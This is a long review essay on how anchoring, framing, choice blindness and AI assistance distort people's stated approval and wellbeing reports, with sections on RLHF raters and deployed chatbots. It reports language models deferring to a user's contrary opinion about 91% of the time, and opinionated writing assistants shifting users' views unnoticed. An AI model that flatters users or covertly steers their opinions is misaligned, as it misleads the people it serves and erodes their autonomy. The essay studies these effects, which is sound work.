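In their explanation, people often have a range of acceptable prices rather than an exact figure. Suppose a woman thinks anything from $5 to $30 is reasonable for a bottle of ordinary wine, and someone asks whether she would pay $25. She may say yes for hardly any reason, but her answer then becomes a precedent. To be consistent, she must value a rare wine at more than $25, and her later prices will fit together so well that an economist who saw only those would think he had discovered what wine is worth to her.

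A shopper might take a number as a hint about quality, so the other experiments used things that people could sample first. At the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, 132 people listened to a high-pitched scream for 30 seconds. Some then said whether they would hear it again for 10 cents, and others for 50 cents. Everyone then named the smallest payment they would accept for 10, 30 and 60 seconds of the noise, and did this three times. Both groups wanted more for longer sounds, in much the same proportions, but the 50-cent group asked for more than the 10-cent group, and the gap did not close with practice.

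| What people valued | The arbitrary number | Answer after a low number | Answer after a high number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annoying sound | 10 or 50 cents | 40 cents | 60 cents |
| Sound ten times as long | First three digits of social security number, as dollars and cents | $3.55 | $5.76 |
| Annoying sound, sold by auction | 10 cents or $1 | 43 cents | $1.30 |
| Vinegary drink, measured in seconds of sound | 1 or 3 minutes | 82 seconds | 162 seconds |

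In the auction, people bid in groups of six to eight and could see one another's bids. Bids within a group converged over time, but bids still differed between groups that had started from different numbers. Agreement within a group was therefore not evidence that its members had found the right price, because they had all seen the same number at the start.

In two experiments, the anchor had no detectable effect on how people compared the noise with other unpleasant experiences. In one, after pricing the longer sounds, participants ranked five minutes of the noise against ten everyday annoyances. On average it came second, behind just missing a bus and slightly ahead of buying spoiled milk. In the other, people chose between the noise and having a finger squeezed in a vise. The noise was chosen by 72% of one anchor group and 64% of the other, a difference that could easily be due to chance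 with 44 people. The experiment with the vinegary drink showed that anchors can also distort comparisons between two experiences, but its anchor was a length of sound, and people had to answer in the same unit.

If this is right, a score is easier to influence than a choice. Suppose the translator's company asks her whether her satisfaction is above or below 8 out of 10, and then asks for the exact figure. The 8 may raise her answer. It should have less effect on whether she says she would rather go back to translating without the assistant, although the evidence for that comes from small groups.

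In *Tom Sawyer and the Construction of Value*, Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec argued that people sometimes don't know whether an experience is good or bad for them, even after trying a sample. In one study, students who had first considered paying to hear Ariely read poetry were keener to attend for free than those who had first considered being paid to listen.

### How well the anchoring results have held up

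Maniadis, Tufano and List (2014), in *One Swallow Doesn't Make a Summer*, repeated the experiment with the 30-second scream on 116 students in Bologna. The average price was 25.2 cents after the 50-cent question and 19.6 cents after the 10-cent question. This difference of about 29%, compared with 50% in the original, could easily have been due to chance. Like the original researchers, they counted answers above a dollar as 101 cents. Without that adjustment, the two averages were almost identical.

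The psychologists Uri Simonsohn, Joe Simmons and Leif Nelson replied in a post on their blog Data Colada, *Forthcoming in the American Economic Review* (2013), that the Bologna results were not a failure to replicate. The results were compatible with both no effect and a sizable one. Nearly half of the prices were 10 cents or less, so a low anchor had little room to pull them down. Simonsohn repeats the social security experiment with his students every year, and that year they priced a ticket to see Jerry Seinfeld. The three count the students' results as a successful replication, along with one by another team that used real purchases.

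Other attempts have been less successful. Drew Fudenberg, David Levine and Zacharias Maniadis found "very weak anchoring effects" for ordinary goods, according to their abstract, quoted in the blog post *Replicating anchoring effects*. Yoon, Fong and Dimoka (2019), in *The robustness of anchoring effects on preferential judgments*, note that anchoring is robust in its classic form, where people estimate a fact, but that studies of preferences have given inconsistent results.

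The largest review, *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, combines 2,601 estimates. The average effect is large, at 0.825 standard deviations, and remains large after a correction for journals' tendency to publish positive results. But the effect shrinks or disappears when the number is visibly random, or when people have a financial incentive to answer carefully. The social security experiment was striking because it found an effect under both conditions. Anchors clearly influence many judgements, but it is much less certain that a meaningless number can set the value of something a person has just experienced.

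Ariely's record is another reason to rely on independent replications. In September 2026, *Psychological Science* retracted a 2002 paper on deadlines that he had co-written. Retraction Watch's *Procrastination study by Duke's Dan Ariely retracted after sleuths find signs of data tampering* (2026) reports that the Data Colada team found the signs of tampering, and that this was Ariely's second retraction. Neither retraction concerns the anchoring experiments. In 2013, Data Colada tested the anchoring paper's statistics and concluded that selective reporting was an unlikely explanation. But that test assumes the data are genuine, and nobody can recheck the data from the scream experiment because they are lost, as Maniadis and colleagues learned when they asked for them.

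Röseler, Weber and colleagues looked at more than 50,000 anchored estimates in *Measurements of Susceptibility to Anchoring are Unreliable* and found that existing measures of individual susceptibility don't work reliably. Even if a company learns that an anchor raised its average score, it therefore can't rely on these measures to tell whose scores rose or to exclude the people who are most easily anchored.

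### Moral judgements and the wording of a case

In a 1981 experiment, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described a disease that would kill 600 people. One group chose between saving 200 people for certain and a one-third chance of saving all 600. The other group chose between 400 people dying for certain and a one-third chance that nobody would die. The options are the same in both versions, but 72% of the first group took the certain option, compared with only 22% of the second.

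Researchers used to treat results like this as more evidence that almost anything could sway people's judgements. Priming studies seemed to show, for example, that people judge wrongdoing differently if they are sitting at a dirty desk. Knobe (2025), in *Priming Effects Are Fake, but Framing Effects Are Real*, points out that the priming results have failed badly to replicate, while framing research still looks very solid. He concludes that framing effects need an explanation that doesn't portray the mind as generally unstable.

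Knobe suggests that a person can have several steady intuitions that contradict one another. When he looks at the disease problem, it seems to him that the certain option is right in the first version, that the gamble is right in the second, and that the right answer can't differ between them. All three impressions persist when he considers them together, just as a visual illusion persists after someone measures the lines. His earlier review, *Philosophical Intuitions Are Surprisingly Stable Across Both Demographic Groups and Situations* (Knobe 2021), distinguished this kind of inconsistency from instability, where the same question gets different answers from different groups or in different situations.

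Knobe's account is reassuring in that it treats people's intuitions as steady, but it raises a problem for surveys. A company could detect unstable answers by asking the same question twice, but if people have steady intuitions that conflict, the same wording will get the same answer every time. The translator's company could ask about "time the assistant has given back to you" every three months for years and take the steady results as a sign that its measure is reliable, when only a change of wording would reveal the conflict.

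The philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong argued that framing makes moral intuitions too unreliable to trust without independent support. Joanna Demaree-Cotton replied in *Do Framing Effects Make Moral Intuitions Unreliable?* (2016) that a statistically significant effect doesn't show how many judgements the frame changed. She estimated from the experiments behind his argument that roughly 80% of the judgements would have been the same under either wording.

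Later work suggests that even this may overstate the problem. In 2021, Kelsey McDonald, Sinnott-Armstrong and colleagues combined 146 experiments that described the same moral choice in positive or negative terms. When different people read the two versions, the average effect was 0.50 standard deviations, which fell to 0.22 after a correction for publication bias.

### From an average effect to a number of people

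An effect in standard deviations is a poor guide to how many people would switch from no to yes. Many of these experiments used scales of agreement, where the average can move because people agree a little less strongly, even if nobody changes sides. Converting the average into a share of people requires an assumption about how their views are distributed.

Suppose that support for an arrangement follows a bell curve, that people say yes when their support passes some threshold, and that a favourable wording raises everyone's support by *d* standard deviations. If the two wordings leave people about equally far on either side of an even split, then:

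**share who switch = 2Φ(d/2) − 1**

Here Φ(x) is the share of a bell curve that lies below x standard deviations above the average. For *d* = 0.50, Φ(0.25) is about 0.60, so 20% of people would switch, which happens to match Demaree-Cotton's estimate. Fewer would switch if most people were already well past the threshold.

| Effect, in standard deviations | Switch if opinion is evenly divided | Switch if 90% approve under the favourable wording |
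|---|---|---|
| 0.22 (moral framing, corrected) | 9% | 4% |
| 0.50 (moral framing, uncorrected) | 20% | 12% |
| 0.825 (anchoring, average) | 32% | 22% |

These figures don't count people whose switches in opposite directions cancel out, and neither did the earlier comparison of Weijers's versions. The averages also cover very different cases. In the disease problem, at least half of the participants would have changed their answer.

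The same calculation shows how framing changes the strength of approval as evidence. In the earlier example, people approved of 90% of good arrangements and 30% of bad ones, and a yes raised the probability that an arrangement was good from 50% to 75%. A favourable wording that shifted judgements by half a standard deviation would raise those approval rates to about 96% and 49%, so a yes would raise the probability to only 66%. An equally strong unfavourable wording would lower the rates to 78% and 15%, and a yes would raise the probability to 84%.

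So a favourable frame of ordinary size weakens approval as evidence without making it worthless, and approval means more when the question made it harder to give. But even under the unfavourable wording, approval has a likelihood ratio of only about 5, and it would take 19 to reach a 95% probability that the arrangement is good. A complaint means more when the question made approval easier to give. Under the favourable wording, it would lower that probability to about 7%, compared with the earlier 12.5%.

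### Defending a choice one did not make

Framing and anchoring influence an answer before a person gives it. In 2005, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and their colleagues tested how well people recognise an answer they have already given. They showed people pairs of photographs and asked which face was more attractive. The experimenter then handed over the chosen photograph and asked for reasons, but sometimes used sleight of hand to substitute the other one. People noticed only 13% of these swaps at the time. Many explained why they had preferred a face they had turned down, and some mentioned features that only that face had. The researchers called this choice blindness.

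They later tried the trick on moral opinions. Passers-by were given a clipboard and rated how far they agreed with statements such as "The government should not be allowed to monitor people's email." When they turned the page, a patch of paper came away and exposed the opposite statement above their rating. People who had agreed with a ban on monitoring now appeared to have agreed with allowing it. Participants noticed between a third and a half of the reversals on the spot, and many of those who missed one argued for the position they had just rejected.

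People who miss a swap may still have had a real opinion. Someone who reads her own handwriting has good reason to trust it, and may assume she misread the statement the first time. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) mentions a study of pupil size suggesting that some people register the swap without saying so. Moral opinions also held up better than judgements about strangers' faces, which is what we would expect if people know their convictions better than their passing tastes.

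But the swaps can have lasting effects. Wu also describes experiments in which people kept preferring the faces they wrongly believed they had chosen, and others in which reversing people's answers to a political survey shifted how they intended to vote. Once a person has defended an opinion, she may come to hold it, even if someone else supplied it. If the translator's company showed her a summary saying that she had welcomed the change in her social life, her agreement would be poor evidence that she had.

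### The people who rate AI outputs

Developers who train AI systems on people's comparisons of answers usually treat each comparison as a slightly noisy report of a preference the rater already has. Wu tested this by giving 50 online workers 20 pairs of AI responses each. After workers chose a response, Wu sometimes showed them the other one on the next page, labeled as their choice, and asked them to justify choosing it. Workers noticed 18 of the 200 swaps (9%).

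Workers missed 91% of the swaps, but their written reasons clearly defended the wrong response much less often. In 42 cases (21%), the worker praised something that appeared only in the response she had rejected. In 69 cases (34.5%), her reasons fitted the response she had chosen, so she remembered what she liked even though she missed the swap. Another 71 justifications (35.5%), such as "Good response. I like it", were too vague to link to either response. Language models did the initial sorting of the justifications, and the sample of 50 workers was small.

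The swaps also came after the workers had chosen, so their failure to notice does not show that the original choices were arbitrary, and an ordinary platform would have recorded those choices correctly. The study supports only the narrower claim that asking raters to explain a choice is a poor way to check it. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) give more direct evidence about the choices themselves in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback). They place answers on a spectrum from genuine preferences to "non-attitudes", which people produce because someone asked. When they removed the least consistent raters from existing data, the majority verdict on whether something was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts. Random errors should mostly cancel out, but these leaned in particular directions. The remaining raters were not necessarily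 right, since removing people also changes whose views the data represent.

Wu then tested how much wrong labels matter by training small reward models, which learn to predict people's ratings, on data with some of the choices reversed. With 10% of the labels reversed, accuracy on the standard test fell by only 0.9 percentage points, which few developers would notice. Reversing 30% of the labels did the most damage when the pairs were nearly tied, which is also when a rater's preference is likely to be weakest. With half of the labels reversed, the reward model was no better than chance at picking good answers out of a larger set, yet the scores it gave its picks kept rising as the set grew. A developer who watched only those scores would have seen steady progress. Larger models may be less affected, because it took about twice as many wrong labels to halve the signal of the bigger of Wu's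 two models.

Replacing human judges with AI systems doesn't obviously solve the problem. When Wu calmly but falsely told fifteen language models that they had chosen the other answer, nine almost always corrected him. But when he reported their choice accurately and added that he thought the other answer was much better, the typical model deferred to him about 91% of the time. These were mostly small or older models, and stronger ones have since replaced them.

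### The same words credited to an AI

Experimenters can also keep a text the same and change only who readers think wrote it. Yidan Yin, Nan Jia and Cheryl Wakslak did this in *AI Can Help People Feel Heard, but an AI Label Diminishes This Impact* (2024). Participants described a situation they were dealing with and received a reply from a person or an AI system, with a source label that could be false. The AI system's replies made people feel more heard than the human ones did. But people felt less heard when they believed a reply came from an AI system, whoever wrote it.

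Matan Rubin and colleagues (2025) found the same pattern in nine studies with 6,282 participants. All the messages were written by AI, and people rated them as more empathic and supportive when they were labeled as human-written. Brian Porter and Edouard Machery (2024) found a similar effect when they asked readers to rate poems by famous poets and AI imitations of their work. Readers who believed that AI had written a poem rated it lower on nearly every quality than those who believed a human had, whether or not the label was true. Readers who knew nothing about the authors tended to prefer the imitations.

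One explanation is prejudice. A poem's rhythm is in its words, so a reader who hears a worse rhythm because of the author label is making a mistake. She might reasonably use the label to guess the quality of a poem she hasn't read, but she can judge this one by reading it.

A message of support is different, because part of its value may come from the sender's concern rather than the words. If nobody has been thinking about the reader, "I'm so sorry, I've been thinking about you all day" is false, and she isn't making a mistake by valuing it less. On this reading, the label describes a different outcome, just as a machine that cuts people off from their friends offers a different life from one that doesn't.

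Rubin and colleagues' results favour this second reading for emotional support. The label mattered most for messages that expressed shared feeling and care, whereas a general dislike of AI should have had just as much effect on messages that only showed understanding. People also consistently chose a human when they wanted emotional engagement. Joshua Wenger, Daryl Cameron and Michael Inzlicht found that people make this choice even though they rate the AI system's empathy higher, which is hard to explain if they only want a well-worded reply.

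Rubin and colleagues also found that participants rated a message as less supportive when they suspected that its human sender had used AI to help. The loss of human contact can't fully explain this, because a person still sent the message. Participants may have thought that the sender made less effort, which is a sensible thing to care about, or they may simply have disliked the tool. An experimenter could separate these explanations by telling people that a friend had spent an hour choosing among AI drafts.

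Which rating an evaluator should trust therefore depends on what she wants to know. Readers who don't know who wrote a poem give better evidence about its rhythm, but for a friendship or a message of comfort, people who know who they are dealing with give better evidence, even if their ratings are lower. The translator knows that she spends her evenings talking to an assistant, so her approval of those conversations already takes that into account. She may not know that her new friends' assistants draft their messages to her, and she might stop approving of the friendships if she found out.

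### Opinions that arrive with the suggested text

A writing assistant can affect people's opinions while they are putting them into words. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Maurice Jakesch and colleagues asked 1,506 people to write a short post about whether social media is good for society. They gave some of them an assistant that suggested how to continue their sentences and was set up to favour one side. Those people's posts leaned towards that side, and so did their answers to a survey afterwards.

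Some of this could be ordinary persuasion, since a suggestion may contain a good argument that the writer hadn't considered. Sterling Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues tested this in two further experiments with 2,582 people, who wrote about contested social issues. Participants' attitudes again moved towards the assistant's position. The shift was smaller when people read similar suggestions as plain text, so the arguments alone don't account for the whole effect. Most participants didn't notice that the suggestions were biased or that their views had shifted. Warning them about the bias before or after they wrote did not reduce the shift.

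The experiments on choice blindness and anchoring suggest why writing with an assistant might change people's opinions. People tend to stand by what they believe they have said, and a first answer can become a precedent for later ones. An assistant that suggests the first sentence may supply that precedent, though this is a conjecture. A survey given straight after a writing task also can't show how long a new opinion lasts.

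A biased survey question can change a person's answer but leaves her opinion largely unchanged, so a fairer question might still reveal what she thinks. A fairer question is less likely to help if her opinion has changed too. The translator's assistant has drafted her messages for three years, including those declining invitations from her two old friends. If the assistant kept writing that she was too busy to meet, she may now believe it, and she would say so however carefully the company worded its question.

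## Field studies comparing choices with later wellbeing

Experiments show that a question's wording can change people's answers, but not whether the people whose answers changed would have lived better or worse as a result. To find that out, researchers have to follow people after they choose. They also have to account for differences between the groups they compare. People who quit their jobs, for example, differ from people who stay, so researchers can learn little about the effects of quitting by simply comparing the two.

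### Letting a coin decide

In *Heads or Tails* (2020), the economist Steven Levitt avoided this problem by using a virtual coin toss. In 2013 he opened a website for people who couldn't decide whether to make a change, from growing a beard to leaving a partner. Visitors rated their happiness, said how likely they were to make the change, and tossed the coin. Heads usually meant making the change, and tails meant leaving things alone for at least two months. Over about a year he collected 22,511 usable tosses, including 2,186 about quitting a job and 1,686 about breaking up. He surveyed people two and six months later, along with a friend or relative if they had named one.

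After two months, about 63% of those who replied had followed the coin toss, compared with the 50% expected if they had ignored it. The coin had less influence on decisions that outside raters considered important. Heads raised the share of people who made an important change by 11 percentage points, and the share who made a less important one, such as going on a diet, by 36.

Six months after tossing a coin over an important decision, people who had made the change were about one point happier, on a scale from 1 to 10, than people who hadn't. But the people who changed were also younger and less likely to be married, among other differences. Levitt therefore compared people by how their coin had landed, which was random:

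**effect of changing = (happiness after heads − happiness after tails) / (share who changed after heads − share who changed after tails)**

Levitt's estimate for important decisions was 2.15 points. The heads group was about 0.24 points happier than the tails group, but the coin had changed what only 11% of people did, so Levitt attributed the whole gap to them and divided it by their share (0.24 / 0.112 = 2.15). The 2016 version of *Heads or Tails* describes this as about one standard deviation, which is a very large effect. The true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 0.9 to 3.4 points.

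The division also magnifies errors. Suppose a woman who wanted to leave her job gets tails, leaves anyway, and feels slightly uneasy about having defied the coin. If effects like this made the heads group 0.1 points happier than the tails group, the estimate would be 0.9 points too high. Levitt has to assume that the coin affected happiness only through what people did. His estimate for quitting a job, 5.2 points on a scale that spans nine, is hard to believe, and the coin changed only 7% of those decisions.

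The participants were also unusual, as most had come through Levitt's *Freakonomics* podcast and blog, and they tended to be young, male and highly educated. All of them were willing to use a coin toss to help with a personal decision. The six-month analysis of important decisions covers 2,874 of the 8,026 people who tossed, partly because the study ended before some of them were due a second survey. Happier people replied more often, but this was about equally true after heads and after tails, so it probably didn't cause the difference in happiness between the two groups.

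People might also persuade themselves that a painful break-up was worth it, so Levitt asked their friends how happy they were. Among participants who replied after six months and whose friends did too, those who had made an important change rated themselves 1.3 points happier than those who hadn't, and their friends rated them 1.4 points happier. This supports the simple comparison between people who made a change and people who didn't, but Levitt had too few friends' reports to check the estimate based on the coin toss.

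### What the coin suggests about staying put

If people are evenly torn and care only about happiness, those who make a change because of a coin toss should end up about as happy, on average, as those who stay put because of one. Levitt found that those who changed were happier, and concluded that people are too cautious about big changes. In the press release, *Study finds people are more satisfied after quitting the status quo* (2020), he suggested as a rule of thumb that people who can't decide should choose the change. This rule is for people who are torn, so it doesn't give someone who is content in her marriage a reason to leave.

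People can be torn between two options even when they expect one to make them happier. A man may think he would be happier without his job but hesitate because his daughter's school fees depend on it. If he quits because of a coin toss and is happier six months later, that doesn't necessarily mean he was biased towards staying. He may have known he would be happier but thought the school fees mattered just as much. Experiments that reverse the starting point also leave open whether people favour the status quo out of bias or because they value something besides happiness.

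Levitt also asked people after two months whether they had made the correct decision. The table gives the estimated effect of making a change, with "correct" scored as 1, "wrong" as 0 and anything else as one half.

| Kind of decision | Approval of the decision, two months | Happiness, two months | Happiness, six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Important | +0.46 | +0.55 (could be chance) | +2.15 |
| Less important | +0.29 | −0.07 (could be chance) | −0.08 (could be chance) |

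On less important matters, making a change left people much more likely to approve of their decision but no happier. People who tried to break a bad habit because of a coin toss approved of having tried, although their friends reported that only about one in five had succeeded after two months. They may reasonably value the attempt, but they may also be defending a choice because it is now theirs, as people did in the experiments that swapped their answers.

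For individuals, approval was weakly related to how things went. Saying that the decision was correct had a correlation of 0.18 with happiness at the time, and 0.13 with saying four months later that life had improved since the toss. If both answers were evenly split between yes and no, a correlation of 0.13 would mean that about 57% of people who approved of their decision later reported an improvement, compared with 50% of everyone. Levitt notes that such links were somewhat stronger for important decisions. Some mismatch is expected because happiness depends on much besides one decision, but a company that asked the translator whether she was right to adopt her assistant would learn little about how happy she was.

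### Choosing something other than happiness

In *What Do You Think Would Make You Happier?*, Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues (2012) asked people whether they would choose the option they expected to make them happier. They surveyed 2,699 people, drawn from patients in a Denver doctor's waiting room, a representative sample of American adults, and students at Cornell University. One scenario offered a job paying $80,000 with time for seven and a half hours of sleep, or a job paying $140,000 with time for only six. Participants said which job would give them a happier life and which they would take. The researchers note that Nozick's machine is an extreme version of this choice.

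Across all the scenarios, people said they would choose the option they thought would make them happier 83% of the time. The exceptions mostly went one way, whereas careless answering should produce errors in both directions. In Denver, 12% of people thought they would be happier with more sleep but said they would take the money, and only 1% said the reverse. In every scenario that traded time, friends or a family visit for more money or income, people's choices favoured money more than their predictions of happiness did.

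The students also rated each option on eleven other aspects of life. Of these, sense of purpose, control over one's life, the family's happiness and social status best explained the choices that predicted happiness did not. Predicted happiness was still by far the best single predictor of choice, accounting for 38% of the variation within scenarios. Adding the other eleven aspects raised this to only 41%.

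Some of the disagreement came from asking the same people what they would choose and what would make them happier, which may have hinted that the answers ought to differ. When Benjamin and colleagues put the two questions to separate groups, the average gap between the share who chose an option and the share who thought it would make them happier fell from 10.8 percentage points to 7.4. These choices were hypothetical, but in a 2014 study the same team surveyed 561 medical students who had just ranked the hospitals where they wanted to train, a ranking that helped decide where they worked. The trade-offs in those rankings also differed from the trade-offs implied by the students' predictions of their own happiness.

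*The Unhappy Quest for a Happiness Index*, in UCLA Anderson Review, reports that such choices led Benjamin's team to question whether the pursuit of happiness really drives what people choose. An economist could instead call every one of these choices a mistake. The team's results also offer another explanation for some of Levitt's findings. If people give money more weight when choosing than when predicting happiness, those who are torn about leaving a well-paid job will tend to be happier if they leave. A coin toss that leads them to quit would then raise their happiness even if they had no attachment to the status quo.

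### A month without Facebook

Both of these studies relied on decisions people were already considering or had to imagine. In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues (2020) studied something people used every day. They asked 2,743 American Facebook users how much money they would want to deactivate their accounts for the four weeks before the 2018 midterm election. The median answer was about $100. The researchers randomly chose some of those who asked for less than $102 and paid them to deactivate.

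The people who left gained about an hour a day and spent more time with family and friends and watching television alone. They knew less about the news and held less polarised political views. Their overall wellbeing, measured by questions about happiness, life satisfaction, anxiety and similar matters, rose by 0.09 standard deviations, enough to move an average person from the 50th percentile to about the 54th. Their answers to brief text messages asking how they felt at that moment also showed an improvement, but it was small enough to be due to chance.

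After a month off Facebook, participants asked for up to 14% less than the comparison group to stay off for another four weeks, and they continued to use it less. Time away had made them slightly happier on average and, consistent with that, had slightly lowered the value they placed on Facebook. But most still wanted a substantial payment to stay off.

Part of that price may reflect habit or a failure to foresee how little users would miss Facebook. But someone who misses news of a cousin's wedding has lost something even if her mood improves. Allcott, Braghieri and their coauthors shifted their emphasis between versions of their paper. In an earlier abstract, they called the effect of such misjudgements "likely minor" next to the large benefits of Facebook. In the final one, they concluded that traditional measures may overstate those benefits.

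Allcott and a larger team reported two bigger trials, with more than 35,000 users in total, in *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (2025). People who stayed off Facebook for the six weeks before the 2020 election improved by 0.060 standard deviations more on an index of happiness, depression and anxiety than people who stayed off for only the first week. For Instagram, the difference was 0.041 standard deviations. Leaving therefore seems to improve wellbeing slightly on average, but with an average gain this small, many people could still have been worse off for leaving.

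### Users who wish the product away

A user who quits Facebook on her own still lives among people who use it. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025) separated college students' wish to use TikTok or Instagram from their wish for the platform to exist. Students stated how much they would need to be paid to deactivate for four weeks while everyone else stayed, and how they valued having other students at their university deactivate along with them. Real money could depend on their answers.

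In the 2023 working paper, Bursztyn and colleagues reported that users wanted an average of $59 to leave TikTok if everyone else stayed, but would pay an average of $28 to have everyone leave, themselves included. For Instagram the figures were $47 and $10. A company that looked only at what users wanted to be paid to leave individually would conclude that it was doing them a lot of good. Large shares of active users said they would prefer the platforms not to exist.

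The two answers are consistent because a student who leaves alone misses the jokes and invitations that pass through the app, but if everyone leaves, her friends have to make their plans some other way. Similarly, Weijers's participants were more willing to enter an experience machine if their friends had already entered their own. TikTok and Instagram can gain this kind of approval without making anyone's life better, because they can make life worse for people who stay away.

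These valuations show that a person can approve of using a product and disapprove of a world in which everyone uses it. The translator could feel the same way about her assistant. The valuations come from students and cover only a month without the platforms, so they don't show how happy anyone would be if the platforms disappeared for good.

### Predicting one's own feelings

People can also choose badly because they wrongly predict how an outcome will feel. The psychologists Daniel Gilbert and Timothy Wilson called predictions of one's own feelings affective forecasts. For a 1998 paper, they and their colleagues asked assistant professors how they would feel in the years after winning or losing a permanent post. The professors expected losing to make them much less happy for several years, but former colleagues who had lost were about as happy as those who had won.

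Gilbert and Wilson used the term "impact bias" for the tendency to overestimate how strong future feelings will be or how long they will last. Someone imagining a rejection focuses on it and forgets that she will also be eating lunch, raising children and following a football team. She also underestimates how quickly she will find reasons to think it was for the best.

That ability to find reasons can make approval depend on whether people can reverse their choice. Gilbert and Jane Ebert (2002) let photography students keep one of their two best prints. Students who had to make a final choice ended up liking their print more than those who could swap it over the next few days. Other students didn't foresee this, and most preferred a course that let them change their minds. If the same thing happens with larger choices, the translator may grow fonder of her new working life as her old skills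 fade and going back becomes harder.

The main dispute is over how large the impact bias is. Linda Levine and colleagues (2012) argued that in many experiments, participants' predictions and later reports answered different questions. Participants took the first question to mean how they would feel about an event, such as an election result. Weeks later, when they were hardly thinking about the event, they reported how they felt in general. When Levine's team made clear that both questions were about the event, people predicted the intensity of their feelings fairly accurately. Wilson and Gilbert (2013) replied that many studies without this flaw still found the bias, and Levine's team disputed their reading of those studies.

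Both sides can accept that people usually predict correctly whether an event will make them feel better or worse. Most professors, for example, expect losing a job to make them unhappy. Forecasts may therefore be good enough for choosing between a clearly pleasant option and a clearly unpleasant one, but still mislead people about how much to sacrifice for the pleasant one.

Other people's experience can help people predict what they will enjoy. In a small 2009 study by Gilbert, Wilson and colleagues, women predicted how much they would enjoy a five-minute speed date. Their errors were about half as large when they knew how much another woman had enjoyed meeting the same man as when they saw his photograph and profile. Most of the women expected the profile to be more useful. It is less clear that other people's reports help with changes that alter a person's tastes, as in Paul's vampire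 example.

### Happiness reports as a yardstick

These studies test one kind of self-report against another. The translator's approval can't settle whether her life is going well, but neither can her happiness score if the assistant has affected how she arrives at it. In simplified form:

**change in reported happiness = change in felt happiness + change in how the person uses the scale**

Suppose a woman rated her wellbeing 7 before she had an AI assistant and rates it 8 now. She may feel better. Or she may feel the same but have become used to quieter friendships, so that she now gives an 8 to the kind of evening she once gave a 7. Or her preferences may have adapted, in which case she does feel better but isn't necessarily better off.

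People's current health can affect how they judge a condition, even one they have experienced. Dylan Smith and colleagues (2006) asked current and former colostomy patients how many years of life they would give up to live without a colostomy, an opening in the abdomen through which waste leaves the body. Former patients would give up more years than current patients, although both groups knew from experience what living with one was like. Current patients may have adapted, former patients may have misremembered, or each group may have been defending the life it had.

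Adaptation is not always complete, however. Richard Lucas and colleagues (2004) followed more than 24,000 Germans for up to 15 years and found that people who had lost a job remained somewhat less satisfied on average, even after finding another. Levitt likewise found no sign that the gains from a major change had faded after six months. This matters because happiness surveys would be useless for judging any lasting arrangement if people always returned to the same score.

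Some people give high scores more readily than others. Randomly assigning people to groups addresses this problem because both groups will contain such people, but it doesn't help if the treatment itself changes how people score. Someone who leaves Instagram stops seeing her friends' holidays. She might enjoy her weekends more, or she might enjoy them just as much as before but rate them higher because she sees fewer holidays to compare them with.

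Friends' reports provide a partly independent check, because the scales they use to rate wellbeing may not have changed. But friends can be misled by cheerfulness, and they can't see a deception that the person hasn't discovered. The translator's two old friends would be the best people to say whether she has changed, but they hardly see her now. Even a perfect measure of her happiness would show how well her life was going only to someone who accepted hedonism.

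### When approval predicted wellbeing

Choices matched expected happiness best when little else was at stake. Of the Cornell students who expected either an apple or an orange to make them happier, only 5% would choose the other fruit. When the choice was between following a passion and pursuing a more practical career, 38% would choose the option they expected to make them less happy, which for nearly all of them was the practical career. Benjamin and colleagues found that choices and expected happiness agreed least in scenarios resembling decisions that students considered important.

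How well choices match wellbeing also depends on what counts as wellbeing. In Denver, people's choices contradicted their predictions 11% of the time when they were asked about life satisfaction, and 17% when they were asked about happiness. The people choosing were much the same, but someone who thinks wellbeing is life satisfaction would rate their choices as better evidence than a hedonist would.

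Approval given after a choice seems to follow a different pattern. In Levitt's study, people who made an important change approved of it at two months and were clearly happier by six. People who made less important changes also approved of them, but were no happier. A new job alters most of a person's day, so she has plenty of evidence about whether she likes it, whereas someone who has dyed her hair may be reporting only that she likes having done it. The comparison with Benjamin's students is loose, because they predicted their happiness while Levitt's participants reported theirs. But it suggests that for major decisions, an evaluator should give more weight to what people think after living with the result than to what they say they would choose.

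Approval was also a better guide when people had tried the alternative. After a month without Facebook, for example, they asked for less money to stay off it. Approval was a poor guide when people could leave only by themselves, without others leaving too, or when being unable to go back made them fonder of what they had. Both may be true of the translator, who met her new friends through the assistant and whose skills have gone rusty.

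## What users approve of in deployed AI systems

Researchers had to pay people to leave Facebook before they could compare what users thought of it with how they felt without it. AI assistants provide another kind of evidence, because many have thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. When someone clicks one on Claude.ai, Anthropic receives the whole conversation, so its researchers can study what people approved of. They usually can't see what happened to those people afterwards, but other teams have followed chatbot users for weeks or months.

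### How often conversations carry a risk

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) classified 1.5 million conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. Sharma and McCain worked at Anthropic, which makes Claude. The paper calls a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgements are not authentically hers, or her actions go against her values. Values here means lasting principles that guide her in many situations, not passing preferences.

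They illustrate this with a plan to clear a local forest. An assistant might convince a resident that the forest is only scrubland, when endangered species live there. Or she might know the facts but come to rank jobs above wildlife under pressure she doesn't notice. Or she might be clear about the facts and her values, but submit a public comment drafted by the assistant that doesn't express her view.

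Losing a skill doesn't count as disempowerment unless the person needs it to see the world accurately or act on her values. Deferring to someone doesn't automatically count either. By this definition, the translator's rusty language skills don't disempower her, but the messages her assistant wrote to her old friends might, if she values loyalty and the messages made her seem indifferent.

Transcripts rarely show what someone's values are, so Sharma and colleagues mainly measured disempowerment *potential*, or whether a conversation was the kind that could have these effects. Visits to the doctor also have this potential, because the doctor controls the treatment and much of what the patient knows about it.

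One Claude model first discarded conversations with little relevance, such as purely technical work, and those in which the user had malicious aims. A stronger Claude model graded the rest from "none" to "severe". For beliefs, letting a wrong statistic pass was mild, while confirming a delusion was severe. For values and actions, the severe grade meant that the user systematically handed over moral judgements, or handed over many decisions in different areas of life. Anthropic published approximate rates for each grade:

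| What the conversation could distort | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgements | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Actions | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

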